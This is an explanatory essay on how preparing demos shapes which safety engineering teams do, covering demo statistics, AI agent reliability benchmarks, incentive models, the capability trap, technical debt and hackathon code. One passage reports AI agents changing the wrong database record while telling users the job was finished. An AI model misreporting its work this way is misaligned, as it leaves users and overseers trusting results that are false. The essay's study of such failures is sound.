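# How demo-driven development shapes which safety engineering gets done

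## What a demo shows and what it leaves out

A demo shows a piece of technology to people who did not build it, such as managers, customers or investors. In demo-driven development, a team chooses what to build first based on what it will show at the next demo. These teams usually also work towards milestones with announced dates, such as launches, that other people use to judge their progress.

Demo-driven development matters for safety because a demo shows its audience only part of a system. A safeguard is any part of a system or process meant to prevent, detect or limit harm. Some safeguards are easy to show. Others make no difference that an audience would notice when all goes well, so a team with a demo coming up has an obvious reason to postpone work on them until afterwards.

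Three practitioner accounts of demo-driven development all describe demos setting the order of the work, but they disagree about what the term covers and whether the practice is good. Userled's *Demo Driven Development Explained* describes approvingly how the marketing-software company holds a demo every two weeks and starts each planning session from what the team would like to show at the next one. In *Against Demo Driven Development*, the engineer who blogs as szeitlin describes people building things specifically to show them off and rushing to meet arbitrary deadlines, and likens this to teaching to a test. The post adds that demo days can be especially demoralising for backend teams, because databases and servers give an audience little to look at. Jdon's *DDD vs DDD* uses the term only for a misreading of agile methods, in which a team skips design, starts coding on the first day and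 decides what to do next from the reaction to each demo.

### Where the habit comes from, and what it does well

Demo-driven development comes partly from agile software development, a family of methods that replaced long plans with short cycles of building and review. In *The Art of Agile Development*, Shore (2008) tells teams to produce working software every week and demonstrate it in about ten minutes to anyone who wants to come. At the end, the team asks its executive sponsor, "Is our work to date satisfactory?" and "May we continue?" The second question gives the sponsor a regular chance to stop the project. If a project is in trouble because it can't produce anything worth showing, the sponsor finds out within weeks, whereas a team working from a long plan might hide the problem for a year.

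Startups also show their work to raise money. *Software Startup Practices* (2021), a case study of how young companies work, lists among the common practices startup events, which offer expert feedback and a chance to meet investors. It also lists prototypes as a way to validate a product or feature.

The slogan of demo-driven development, "Demo or die", comes from the MIT Media Lab, which Nicholas Negroponte co-founded and ran for its first twenty years. It was a reply to the academic "publish or perish". In *Terms and Conditions*, Negroponte (2019) recalls walking into the designer Muriel Cooper's lab and seeing a wall clock with the letters of the phrase in place of the numbers. He did not coin the phrase, but perhaps Cooper did. Joi Ito, a later director, proposed replacing it in a 2014 TED talk. According to *Instead of futurists, let's be now-ists*, an account of the talk, Ito recalled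 Negroponte saying that the demo only had to work once, and offered "Deploy or die" instead because work counts only when it reaches the real world.

Demos at the Media Lab sometimes led to safety engineering. According to BBVA OpenMind, an executive from the electronics company NEC watched the magicians Penn and Teller perform with the lab's Spirit Chair, which sent an electric field through the performer's body to control music, and thought of car seats. Within a year NEC had a prototype to show its customers, and soon afterwards it announced a sensor that could distinguish a forward-facing baby from a rear-facing one and signal the airbag when not to deploy. A written report on field sensing might never have caught the executive's attention.

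In the best-remembered demo of One Laptop per Child, Negroponte's later project, he throws the laptop across a stage. Hack_Curio, a site about hacker culture, treats the performance as a masterful example of how demos keep people invested in unrealistic promises. The project had promised that children would be able to repair the laptops, but repairs turned out to require spare parts and technical skill. The throw could show that the case was sturdy, but not what would happen to a broken laptop in a village a year later.

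Demos are usually justified by the early feedback they bring, which helps only if the team uses it. *The entrepreneurial logic of startup software development* (2021), a study of 40 software startups, found that many fail to learn from their minimum viable products, the rough first versions built to test an idea. Time to market, available skills and internal incentives drove development, and founders tolerated the waste without treating the product as an experiment. The way teams present demos can also limit feedback. Atomic Object's *Client-Driven Demos*, based on a software consultancy's experience, criticizes teams for rehearsing every click and keystroke for fear of meeting a bug in front of the client. The polished walkthrough that results suits executives but draws little real feedback from the people who will use the software.

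### What a clean demo proves

A successful demo proves that at least one path through the system works, on that machine and with that input. This can matter a lot for a new idea, because it shows the idea is possible, but it can't establish that the system always works. A failed demo can prove more, because one failure is enough to refute that claim.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, described the difference between a demo and a product in a talk to startup founders in June 2025. Wang (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0*, records the line as "Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()". In the programming language Python, any() returns true if at least one item in a list is true, and all() only if every one is. Karpathy's example, in the transcript of *Software Is Changing (Again)*, was a ride he took around Palo Alto in 2013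 in an early self-driving car from the company now called Waymo, which lasted about thirty minutes without anyone having to intervene. He concluded that self-driving was imminent, but twelve years later he still did not consider the problem fully solved.

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy described turning a demo into a product as a "march of nines". A demo that works 90% of the time has the first nine, 99% is the second, and 99.9% is the third, with each taking about the same amount of work. He estimated that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there. This is an engineer's rule of thumb that nobody has measured across industries. If it is roughly right, a product that needs five nines has about a fifth of its work done when the demo succeeds.

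A system that fails at random on 1% of uses has about an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of getting through a 20-run demo without a failure. Over a million public uses, the same system would fail about 10,000 times.

| True failure rate | Chance of 20 clean runs | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 82% | 10,000 |
| 5% | 36% | 50,000 |
| 14% | 5% | 140,000 |

As the last row shows, 20 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 14% at the usual 95% confidence. That figure is the value of p that solves (1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, approximates it by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs, which gives 15% here. Showing that a failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean runs, more than any audience will sit through, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

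Even the 14% is generous, because it assumes that the 20 runs are a random sample of how the system will be used, and rehearsed runs are not. How much this matters depends on whether failures are spread evenly across tasks or concentrated in some of them. Recent tests of AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) show fairly clearly that failures are concentrated. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, and ran each task 20 times. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of single attempts. If every task had the same odds of success, it would have passed all 20 attempts on about one task in 3,500. It did so on 47.5% of tasks, so its failures were concentrated in the rest. A presenter can learn in rehearsal which tasks work reliably and show only those.

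A presenter who keeps retrying can get an even better demo. The open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 11% of them every time. The gap persists in newer systems. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test on auditing tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs and a 13% chance of succeeding in all eight; for Claude Opus 5.5 the figures were 87% and 44%. Models can also rank differently depending on whether they must succeed once or every time. On the programming tasks of *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for GPT-6 Astra, but it earned full credit on all five runs for only 9 tasks, compared with 15. Claude Opus 5.5 would win if each model were judged by its best demo, but someone who gets a single attempt at each task and needs it to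 be right might well prefer GPT-6 Astra.

A presenter also controls the wording and the setting. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) rewrote task instructions to spell out what would count as success. The share of tasks that an agent running on GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered the share for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 61% to 56%. Customers do not know the best wording, and their screens look different from the one used in rehearsal.

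An audience would miss some failures even if they happened during the demo. Li and colleagues counted cases in which an agent changed the wrong record or entered the wrong status, sometimes while reporting that it had finished the job. People watching the conversation would see only a polite confirmation, because the error is in a database that nobody has opened.

A demo shows more when the audience can use the system themselves, because they try things the team did not rehearse. Karpathy told Patel that a demo he can interact with is "a bit better" than one someone prepared to show him. Even an interactive demo, though, covers only a small sample of the system's behavior on one day.

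### Safeguards an audience can see, and the others

In a demo of an agent that answers customers and issues refunds, the presenter might ask for another customer's address. When the agent refuses, the audience sees a safeguard work. Safety announcements are also visible. A company can publicise a new safety team or publish a system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

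Much of the rest is invisible to the audience, and the demo would run the same without it. Data validation automatically checks that incoming data has the expected form, range and distribution, so it would stop a price feed that had switched from dollars to cents. Monitoring continuously measures a running system and sends alerts that someone must answer. Logs record what the agent did and for whom, and rollback restores the previous version when a new one causes problems.

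Yet these safeguards deal with the failures that the 20 clean runs missed. When a system fails 10,000 times in a million uses, monitoring lets its owner find out before many customers complain, and the logs show which customers to compensate. The safeguards also cover drift, which no demo can sample. Drift is a change over time in the data or the world that makes a model less accurate.

A launch gate is a condition that a product must meet before release. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They suggested that organisations require minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves its pilot. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting these minimums before test runs begin, so that a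 team can't choose them after seeing the results. A product that passes a gate looks the same as it would have without one, and if it fails, outsiders see a missed milestone.

Visibility also depends on who is watching. An auditor may ask for the alert history and ignore the refusals. Some safeguards are visible but make the demo look worse. Automatic braking, for example, can jolt the passengers. Uber's self-driving unit had restricted such braking before one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

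None of this shows that demos make systems less safe. A team that puts off its data checks until after the demo, but builds them before the first customer arrives, has only changed the order of its work. Karpathy did this harmlessly with MenuGen, his menu-illustrating app: the demo ran on his laptop within hours, and the logins, payments and deployment took another week. A more serious claim is that demos permanently shift effort away from validation and monitoring and toward refusals and announcements. This could happen if the team never does the work it put off. Willison (2025), a software developer, warns that a good enough prototype often faces pressure to go into production, and whatever the team skipped then becomes technical debt, the extra work created later by taking a quicker route now.

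Demos may change which safety work gets done, or only when it gets done. If they change only the timing, the safeguards a demo doesn't show should be in place by the time real users arrive. If those safeguards are missing, the demo is still only one possible cause, because a team short of money or people may skip monitoring even when it has no demo to prepare. A fair test would compare teams that gave demos with similar teams that didn't.

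## Why effort goes to the work that others can see

Whether a team returns to its postponed safeguards after a demo depends partly on what its members gain by doing so. Engineers get little credit for safeguards that no one sees, and they usually have another demo to prepare. In economists' standard model of this situation, a worker divides time between tasks that the employer can and can't measure.

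### A worker with several tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) set out to explain why employment contracts often specified a fixed wage, when simple theories of pay predicted that firms would reward any output they could measure. One of their examples was the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests measure basic skills but miss curiosity and creative thinking, so a teacher whose pay depends on the scores might neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill for the test.

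In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each of two tasks, t₁ and t₂. The employer can't see the effort, only a signal of it, x, which equals the effort plus random error. Pay follows a straight line:

w = β + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂

Here β is the fixed part of the wage, and each α is the reward for one more unit of measured performance. Effort costs the worker C(t₁, t₂), which rises faster the more the worker does. The worker adds effort to each task until the reward for a little more equals its cost, C₁ for the first task and C₂ for the second, so α₁ = C₁ and α₂ = C₂.

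Now suppose the employer can't measure the second task at all, so α₂ is zero. The worker still does some of it, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy work up to a point, and stops where C₂ = 0. If the employer then raises α₁, the worker does more of the first task. When the tasks compete for time, this makes effort on the second task more costly, and the worker cuts back on it:

change in t₂ = −(C₁₂ / C₂₂) × change in t₁

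C₁₂ is how much harder further work on the second task becomes as work on the first increases, and C₂₂ is how much harder it becomes as work on the second increases. If C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, so rewarding the first brings more of the second. Automated tests that make new features quicker to write might be an example.

An employer who understands this will set a weaker reward than the first task alone would justify. The best rate is

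α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, so the numerator subtracts the value of the unmeasured work that the reward displaces. The denominator lowers the rate further if the worker dislikes risk (r) or the measure is noisy (σ²). If the displaced work is valuable enough, the best rate can be zero or negative.

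The conflict is strongest when the worker cares only about total effort, not how it is divided between tasks, and so puts all of it into whichever task pays more. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. If attention to detail is essential, a bonus for finishing on time does more harm than good, and the best contract pays a fixed amount.

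The model assumes that the worker chooses once how to divide the effort, that pay rises in a straight line and that measurement errors follow a bell curve. Holmstrom and Milgrom think it best suits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. Engineers rarely earn a commission on demos, so applying the model to them means treating α more loosely, as everything a good demo brings, including praise, promotion and money for the next project.

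### An engineer's 40 hours

Suppose an engineer has 40 hours to divide between features and safeguards. An hour on features earns the engineer 1 unit of credit and is worth 1 unit to the firm. An hour on safeguards earns only 0.2, because few people notice the failures it prevents, but is worth 1.5 to the firm. Moving an hour from features to safeguards therefore reduces the engineer's credit by 0.8 and increases the value to the firm by 0.5. An engineer who cares only about credit will spend all 40 hours on features. If credit is the part of the value that the firm notices, the firm notices about 13% of what safeguards are worth. It would have to notice two thirds before the engineer had no reason to prefer features.

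If returns were constant, the firm in this example would want all 40 hours spent on safeguards, which would leave no product to protect. Diminishing returns make the example more realistic. Suppose that the tenth hour on either kind of work brings a tenth of the credit and value that the first hour did. With f feature hours and s safeguard hours, the engineer earns the most credit when 1/f = 0.2/s, which gives 33.3 hours of features and 6.7 of safeguards. The firm gets the most value when 1/f = 1.5/s, which gives 16 hours of features and 24 of safeguards. Safeguards therefore get little more than a quarter of the hours the firm would choose.

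Flat pay removes the engineer's reason to favor features, so the engineer may as well follow the firm's preferred split. This works only if promotion and praise are flat too. Flat pay might also reduce the total hours the engineer works. In the first version of the example, where every safeguard hour is worth 1.5, the firm is still better off as long as the engineer works at least 27 hours on safeguards.

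The firm could instead make the safeguard a condition of release. If features earn no credit until the engineer has done 10 hours of safeguard work, the engineer does the 10 hours and spends the other 30 on features. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue more generally that constraints can substitute for rewards when performance is hard to measure. But in the version without diminishing returns, the condition cuts the engineer's credit from 40 to 32, so the engineer has a reason to ask for an exemption or to look for something that passes the check in two hours. The condition also gives the engineer no reason to do more than 10 hours of safeguard work.

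| Arrangement | Feature hours | Safeguard hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour earns the same credit: 1 or 0.2 | 40 | 0 |
| Diminishing returns | 33.3 | 6.7 |
| Diminishing returns and flat pay | 16 | 24 |
| Release requires 10 safeguard hours | 30 | 10 |

Another remedy in the model is to give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and another the tasks that are hardest to measure, and to offer strong rewards only to the first worker. A firm might do this by hiring people to work only on safeguards.

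### Do workers respond this way?

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues tested the model on 126 workers making GPS devices, alarms and clocks in Chinese factories. Managers knew how much each worker produced, but they inspected quality only lightly and did not trace defects to individuals. The researchers offered a bonus for quantity, worth about 40% of base pay, and hired inspectors to check each unit in secret. Productivity rose by 16% and the defect rate by 72%.

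Workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage responded most, with their productivity rising by 29% and their defect rate nearly doubling. Workers already on piece rates barely sped up. In the published version (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), the loss of quality was statistically significant only for those on flat wages. By analogy, a company that starts to reward demos may see a bigger shift than one that has rewarded them for years and adds another reward, because the second company's engineers have already adjusted.

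Earlier studies had mostly found weak trade-offs or none. Hong and colleagues think this is because employers in those studies could usually see the quality as well. When an economics journal paid its referees to submit reports on time, they became faster. Their signed recommendations to the editor got no worse, but their anonymous reports to the authors became slightly shorter. The prediction therefore holds best for work that nobody checks. That describes a monitoring system that no colleague reviews much better than code that another engineer reads line by line.

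### The capability trap

The multitask model describes a single choice. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) explain how repeating that choice can trap an organisation. The title comes from an engineer at a car company they studied. Their research covered more than a dozen cases over a decade, in industries that also included semiconductors, chemicals and oil.

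Repenning and Sterman describe a cycle they call the capability trap. In their account, output depends on the hours people work and on capability, which is how much each hour produces. Machines wear out and procedures become outdated, so capability declines unless someone spends time maintaining it. When output falls short of a target, managers press for more work. People cut their breaks and stay late, and when they have no spare time left, they skip maintenance, training and documentation. This frees hours immediately, but capability later falls, the shortfall grows and managers press harder.

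The trap is hard to notice because results get better before they get worse. Suppose a team spends 30 hours a week on features and 10 on upkeep, and produces 30 units a week. It then moves the upkeep hours to features, and its capability starts falling by 5% a week. Output jumps to 40 units in the first week and stays above 30 until the seventh. The team's total output since the change doesn't fall behind until week 13. If the team holds a demo every two weeks, the first three would all show an improvement, and a quarterly review would find total output about the same as if upkeep had continued. If the team later restarts upkeep, output falls before it recovers, so the team looks worse at its next demo.

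Managers can also draw the wrong lesson from the early gains. Repenning and Sterman imagine a team that needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. Under pressure, people find two hours by cutting breaks and four by skipping improvement work. Managers who don't see the skipped work will think that pressure produced all six hours, three times its real effect, and will apply pressure again when capability falls. This also affected careers in the organisations Repenning and Sterman studied, where people who rescued troubled projects rose to senior positions and were then likely to favor others like themselves.

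Two of their cases show companies getting out of the trap. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, but its plants ran less of the time. Breakdowns were taking mechanics away from the planned maintenance that would have prevented them. A team there built a game that let staff experience the delayed effects of maintenance in a few hours. At plants that had adopted the program by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants without it they rose by 7%.

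BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. The members of one team had known for eight years that the refinery was burning off butane, and how to stop it. They fixed the problem in two weeks for $5,000, which saved $1.5 million a year.

The size of the gains is uncertain because the plants that joined Du Pont's program may have differed from those that didn't, and the Lima figures come largely from conference papers about the refinery's own program. The pressure in these cases came from cost cuts and production targets, not demos. Still, the butane repair shows that a company can leave cheap preventive work undone for years even when it would pay for itself within days.

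### Who gets promoted

If visible work earns more credit, it should also lead to more promotions, and Google has drawn several complaints that it does. *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) describes a process in which committees decided promotions based on self-reviews, peer reviews and managers' appraisals. Managers could also award bonuses, for example when someone completed a project. A committee that relies on these reviews may find a new product easier to appreciate than a year without failures, even though the rules themselves don't favor launches.

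The evidence that committees favored new projects comes from personal accounts. The blogger João Alves quotes a Google Docs team lead whose engineers wanted to fix small bugs but put them behind "projects that looked better to a promotion committee". Johnson (2024), in *To establish value, focus more on high priority projects*, cites Michael Lynch's 2018 account of leaving Google to make the related point that writing documentation did not help an engineer's technical case for promotion. Neither account compares promotion rates for engineers who launched products and those who maintained them. The process has also changed. According to Tech Newsday's *Google warns of fewer promotions in 2023*, managers were leading it by then. A manager may know better than a committee who keeps a system running, but may also favor work that can be shown in the manager's own demos.

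Engineers at other companies have reported different incentives. One engineer interviewed for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) said that writing good code was the way to get a raise or promotion. According to text/plain's *Thoughts on Impact* (2022), an employee's impact at Microsoft includes building on other people's work, although impact is often hard to measure.

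A young company that is trying to survive has strong reasons to put visible progress first, even if it has no promotion committee and everyone gains when the company succeeds. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 161 studies, found that startups had more trouble than large companies supporting responsible-AI work, which includes fairness, privacy and safety. *The Google Incentive Mismatch*, an opinion piece on the blog of the software company Warp, argues that successful startups also drift towards a promotion culture as they grow.

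More than 120 of the studies in the review report that companies often give responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Most of this evidence comes from what practitioners told researchers. Interviews were the main method in 106 studies, and only two ran controlled experiments. People who do responsible-AI work may be more likely than their colleagues to think it gets too little time.

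Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, asked product staff about incentives for using generative AI responsibly. One of the 25 product managers interviewed said that "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In a survey of 303 people in product roles, 37% named a lack of incentives as an obstacle, but 77% said it was unclear what responsibility looked like and 46% lacked resources or tools. Respondents who reported clear incentives were more likely to report audits and bias tests, which take a team's time. They were not significantly more likely to report privacy precautions, which one person can often take with little effort. This fits the multitask model, although a single survey can't show that the incentives caused the audits.

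Averted harm is hard to reward because someone has to estimate what would have happened without the safeguard, whereas a feature team can report how many people used its feature this week. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), a former intern describes trying to prove that a technology company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by adding friction for users. He never saw evidence concrete enough to convince the company.

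Some companies measure some of the work that usually goes unseen. Deng and colleagues cite studies in which employees were evaluated partly on good documentation, which kept them working on it even though it was laborious. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) also suggests changing performance evaluations to make invisible work visible, but warns that more visibility can bring more surveillance. Engineers may also write documents for the score and neglect work that nobody measures.

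### Pride, reputation, liability and customers

Unseen work is not always undervalued. If an hour of safeguard work in the example were worth only 0.2 to the firm, the engineer would be right to spend all 40 hours on features. An engineer can waste time on elaborate alerts for a system that hardly anyone uses. Under the incentive argument, we should expect harmful neglect only when a safeguard is worth more than the credit it brings, and someone has to show that in each case.

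Professional pride can make up the difference. In the simplest version of the example, an engineer who gets more than 0.8 units of satisfaction from each hour of safeguard work will choose safeguards over features. People do take on work that brings little recognition. According to *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (2024), research suggests that much of the work of developing and maintaining open-source software remains invisible. About 80% of the people Smith and colleagues surveyed had adopted at least one responsible-AI practice. But a change in rewards can outweigh pride. The Google Docs engineers cared about polish and still postponed it, and the factory workers on flat wages nearly doubled their defect rate when a bonus gave them a reason to hurry. Pride is probably more likely to get a safeguard built when the work takes an afternoon than when it takes the week before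 a demo.

Reputation helps if people can connect a failure with whoever caused it. When a safeguard is missing, they often can't, because the failure may come long after the engineer responsible has changed teams. The intern in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* had three bosses in a three-month internship. A company can't escape its reputation so easily, and practitioners in the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed often used this argument to persuade leaders to invest in responsible AI. Leaders still have to pass that incentive on to the engineers who would do the work.

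Liability can give people a direct reason to work carefully. Hong and colleagues mention windshield installers who were paid by the piece but had to redo defective work at their own cost, which discouraged them from rushing. For software, some of the best evidence comes from privacy law. Deng and colleagues reviewed four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities. Privacy came first in all four, which they link to existing regulation. Protecting private data was also the most common practice in the survey by Smith and colleagues. In that survey, 47% had taken steps to protect it, while 14% had done adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail. Part of that gap must be because adversarial testing takes more time and skill. The effect of liability also seems to be narrow. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) found that companies rarely prioritized ethics issues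 that couldn't be framed as matters of regulation or product quality, although a crisis could also prompt action.

Customers who pay for reliability notice when a service fails, but this doesn't always prevent neglect. Repenning and Sterman describe how breakdowns at Du Pont's chemical plants cost revenue and damaged the plants' reputation for delivering on time, yet the company still needed a benchmarking study to discover how far behind it was. Urgent complaints can even make the neglect worse by taking people away from prevention to make repairs.

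Customers have more influence when both sides can measure reliability. If a contract specifies how much of the time a service must be available, engineers are measured on keeping it running. They can also use an error budget, an agreed amount of failure after which new releases stop. But these measures cover only the failures they count. For example, a shop could meet its availability target all year while charging customers cents instead of dollars because of a faulty price feed.

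## Technical debt and prototypes that stay in use

An engineer who skips a safeguard before a demo can usually add it later, but by then the technical debt may have grown. Ward Cunningham came up with the debt comparison while working on WyCash, a financial application, and included it in a 1992 conference report. Andrew Clark, in *Technical Debt*, quotes him as writing that a small debt speeds up development if the team soon repays it by rewriting the code. The principal is the postponed work, and the interest is the extra time each later change takes until the team does that work. Cunningham warned that this interest could bring an entire engineering organisation to a standstill.

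Cunningham's meaning of technical debt was narrower than today's, which covers almost any shortcut. In a 2009 talk, transcribed on Speaker Deck, he said that rushing software out was a good idea because the team would learn from it. The team repays the loan by reorganising the program to reflect what it has learned. If it only adds features, it ends up with a program that nobody understands, and all its effort goes on interest. This kind of debt comes from what the team doesn't yet know, so it doesn't include knowingly leaving out the password check to be ready for Friday.

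Martin Fowler's *Technical Debt* covers both cases by classifying debt according to whether a team took it on deliberately and whether doing so was prudent or reckless. Fowler, who writes about software design, also thinks the comparison with loans can mislead. He argues that neglecting a program's design speeds up delivery at first, but that the poor design starts to slow the team down within weeks rather than months. If he is right, a shortcut may well save time before a single demo, but a team that takes shortcuts for every demo in a quarter will probably have less to show at the last one than if it had taken none.

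### Debt in machine-learning systems

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described the forms of debt they had seen at Google. The model is only a small part of a working system. The rest collects and checks data, moves it between programs, delivers predictions and monitors the system for problems, and the audience at a demo sees almost none of it.

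Many of the problems Sculley and colleagues describe come from connections that engineers can't easily see. A model blends all its inputs, so when one input changes, the model may come to weigh the others differently. They call this entanglement, and sum it up as "changing anything changes everything". A model also depends on data that other teams produce. One of those teams may improve a signal for its own purposes and make the model worse without knowing it. Programmers had good tools for tracing dependencies in code, but few for tracing dependencies on data.

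The team that runs a model may not know which programs use its predictions either. Sculley and colleagues use the term "undeclared consumer" for a program that reads the predictions without the team's knowledge, perhaps from a log file. The team then can't tell what an update to the model will break. Two systems can also affect each other through a hidden feedback loop, with no code or data connecting them. For example, if two investment companies each use a model to trade shares, a change to one model moves prices, and the other model reacts.

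Configuration debt builds up in the settings that control which data a model uses and how it learns. A mature system can have more lines of settings than of code, and engineers often treat the settings as an afterthought.

Sculley and colleagues wrote from experience and did not measure any of these costs. They warned that time pressure may lead teams to use a prototype as the finished product. They also recommended rewarding engineers for deleting features and improving monitoring as much as for making a model more accurate. In the multitask model, this would raise the credit for an hour of safeguard work.

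A made-up example shows how the interest on technical debt can grow. A delivery company builds a prototype that predicts when parcels will arrive, partly from their weight. The team skips an automatic check that the weights are in kilograms, which would take four hours to write. Later a new depot starts sending weights in grams, and the model treats its two-kilogram parcels as weighing two tonnes. If only a dashboard uses the predictions, the team spends four hours adding the check and 12 hours correcting the dashboard's records.

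Now suppose the fault appears a year later, when five systems use the predictions, including the website's delivery promises, the drivers' rota and an agent that pays compensation for late parcels. Correcting all five takes 60 hours. Two of them are undeclared consumers, and finding them takes another 20 hours. Including the check itself, the total is 84 hours instead of 16. The repair may also cause new faults. If the rota planners had noticed that the predictions ran late and were subtracting a day by hand, their rota will now be wrong in the other direction.

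### What developers admit in their comments

Developers often record technical debt in code comments such as "TODO: fix this properly", which researchers call self-admitted technical debt. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) compared 159 projects built around large language models with 159 older machine-learning projects and 159 that used no machine learning. An automatic detector flagged 3.95% of the comments in the language-model projects, 4.10% in the older machine-learning projects and 3.23% in the rest. An earlier study by Bhatia and colleagues found twice as much admitted debt in machine-learning projects as in others, so the gap may have narrowed.

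However, the researchers read 377 of the comments the detector had flagged in language-model projects and found that 44% did not admit any debt. Correcting for this would lower the share in those projects from 3.95% to about 2.2%.

The researchers also sorted the admissions by stage of development. Deployment and monitoring had the most, at 30%, while evaluation had 8% and alignment, the training meant to make a model behave as intended, had 4%. Demo-driven development might produce this pattern, since a demo's audience doesn't see how a team deploys and monitors a model. But a stage with more code tends to have more comments of every kind, and several of the deployment comments the researchers quote are about making the system faster, which has little to do with safeguards.

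Developers eventually removed about half of the admissions, with rates of 49.1% in language-model projects, 53.9% in older machine-learning projects and 55.8% in the rest. According to the study, they removed the first admission in a file less than 5% of the time, which would mean that the earliest shortcuts are almost permanent.

These results are inconsistent. In the projects without machine learning, the detector found 14,805 admissions, of which 10,359 were the first in their file. If developers removed 55.8% of the total but only 432 of the first ones, they would have had to remove 7,829 of the other 4,446, which is impossible. The two removal rates probably come from different ways of counting, so the claim about early shortcuts needs better evidence.

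The first study of self-admitted debt, which *Wait For It* (2019) summarises, also found that developers removed only 26.3% to 63.5% of it, depending on the project. It found no correlation between time pressure and the amount of admitted debt, and more experienced developers had created most of it. This is some evidence against the idea that deadlines cause debt, but it isn't conclusive, because a developer in a hurry may skip the comment as well as the safeguard. Counting comments also misses a lot of the debt that developers admit elsewhere. According to *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems* (2024), researchers who studied debt admitted in issue trackers, where teams list bugs and tasks, could trace only 29% of it to the source code.

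Asking developers can reveal debt they never wrote down. In *Exploration of Technical Debt in Start-ups*, Klotins, Unterkalmsteiner and colleagues (2018) analysed responses from 86 start-ups. The companies had built up the most debt in testing, even though they had tried to automate it. Larger teams found their debt harder to control. For *Investigating Issues that Lead to Code Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Ximenes and Alves (2025) asked nine experienced professionals to review a list of possible causes. The professionals settled on 30 and rated 24 highly relevant. Neither study measured how much of the debt came from preparing for demos.

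### From hackathon to product

Hackathons are an extreme form of demo-driven development, because teams have only a day or two to build something before they show it. In *HackRep*, Halmans, Paganini and colleagues (2026) collected 100,356 hackathon projects from the code-hosting site GitHub. They estimated that the average event lasted 36 hours and the average team had three people.

At competitive events, a panel of experts usually judges the projects against criteria announced in advance, and sometimes the audience votes too. Major League Hacking, which supports student hackathons, has published standard rules under which judges consider technology, design, completion and learning, and don't mark a team down for messy code. These rules are reasonable for an event meant to teach people something in a weekend, but under them a team gains nothing from a safeguard unless the judges happen to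 try what it prevents.

Hackathon teams fill gaps in their projects with stubs, pieces of stand-in code that return a fixed answer. Harvard Magazine's *College Hackathons* (2017) describes teams near the deadline forcing their projects to display the desired result even when the code that should produce it doesn't work. The rest of the project may be solid. *The Secret Life of Hackathon Code* (Imam, Dey et al., 2021) traced the code in 22,183 projects and found that 85.56% of the files existed before the event, mostly as parts of established frameworks and libraries. Teams and their helpers created only 9.14% during it. A hackathon project can therefore look more finished than it is, because the screens come from mature software while the login behind them may accept any password.

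Most teams soon stop working on their hackathon projects. Nolte, Chounta and Herbsleb (2020), in *What Happens to All These Hackathon Projects?*, followed 592 projects from 73 hackathons in the spring of 2018. About 35% had at least one code change after the event, but the share fell to 17% by the sixth day and to less than 4% after five months. McIntosh and Hardin studied 11,889 student projects. According to It Will Never Work in Theory's *Do Hackathon Projects Change the World?* (2021), developers made 77% of the changes in the first week, and 7% of the projects were active after six months. An analysis in *The 2nd Workshop on Hacking and Making at Time-Bounded Events* (2019) found later changes in 21% of projects with public code.

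These figures show that few teams go on developing their prototypes in public, but not how many prototypes people still rely on. A company that likes a prototype may move it to a private repository, where researchers can't follow it. Someone may also keep running a prototype without ever changing it, in which case nobody adds the missing safeguards.

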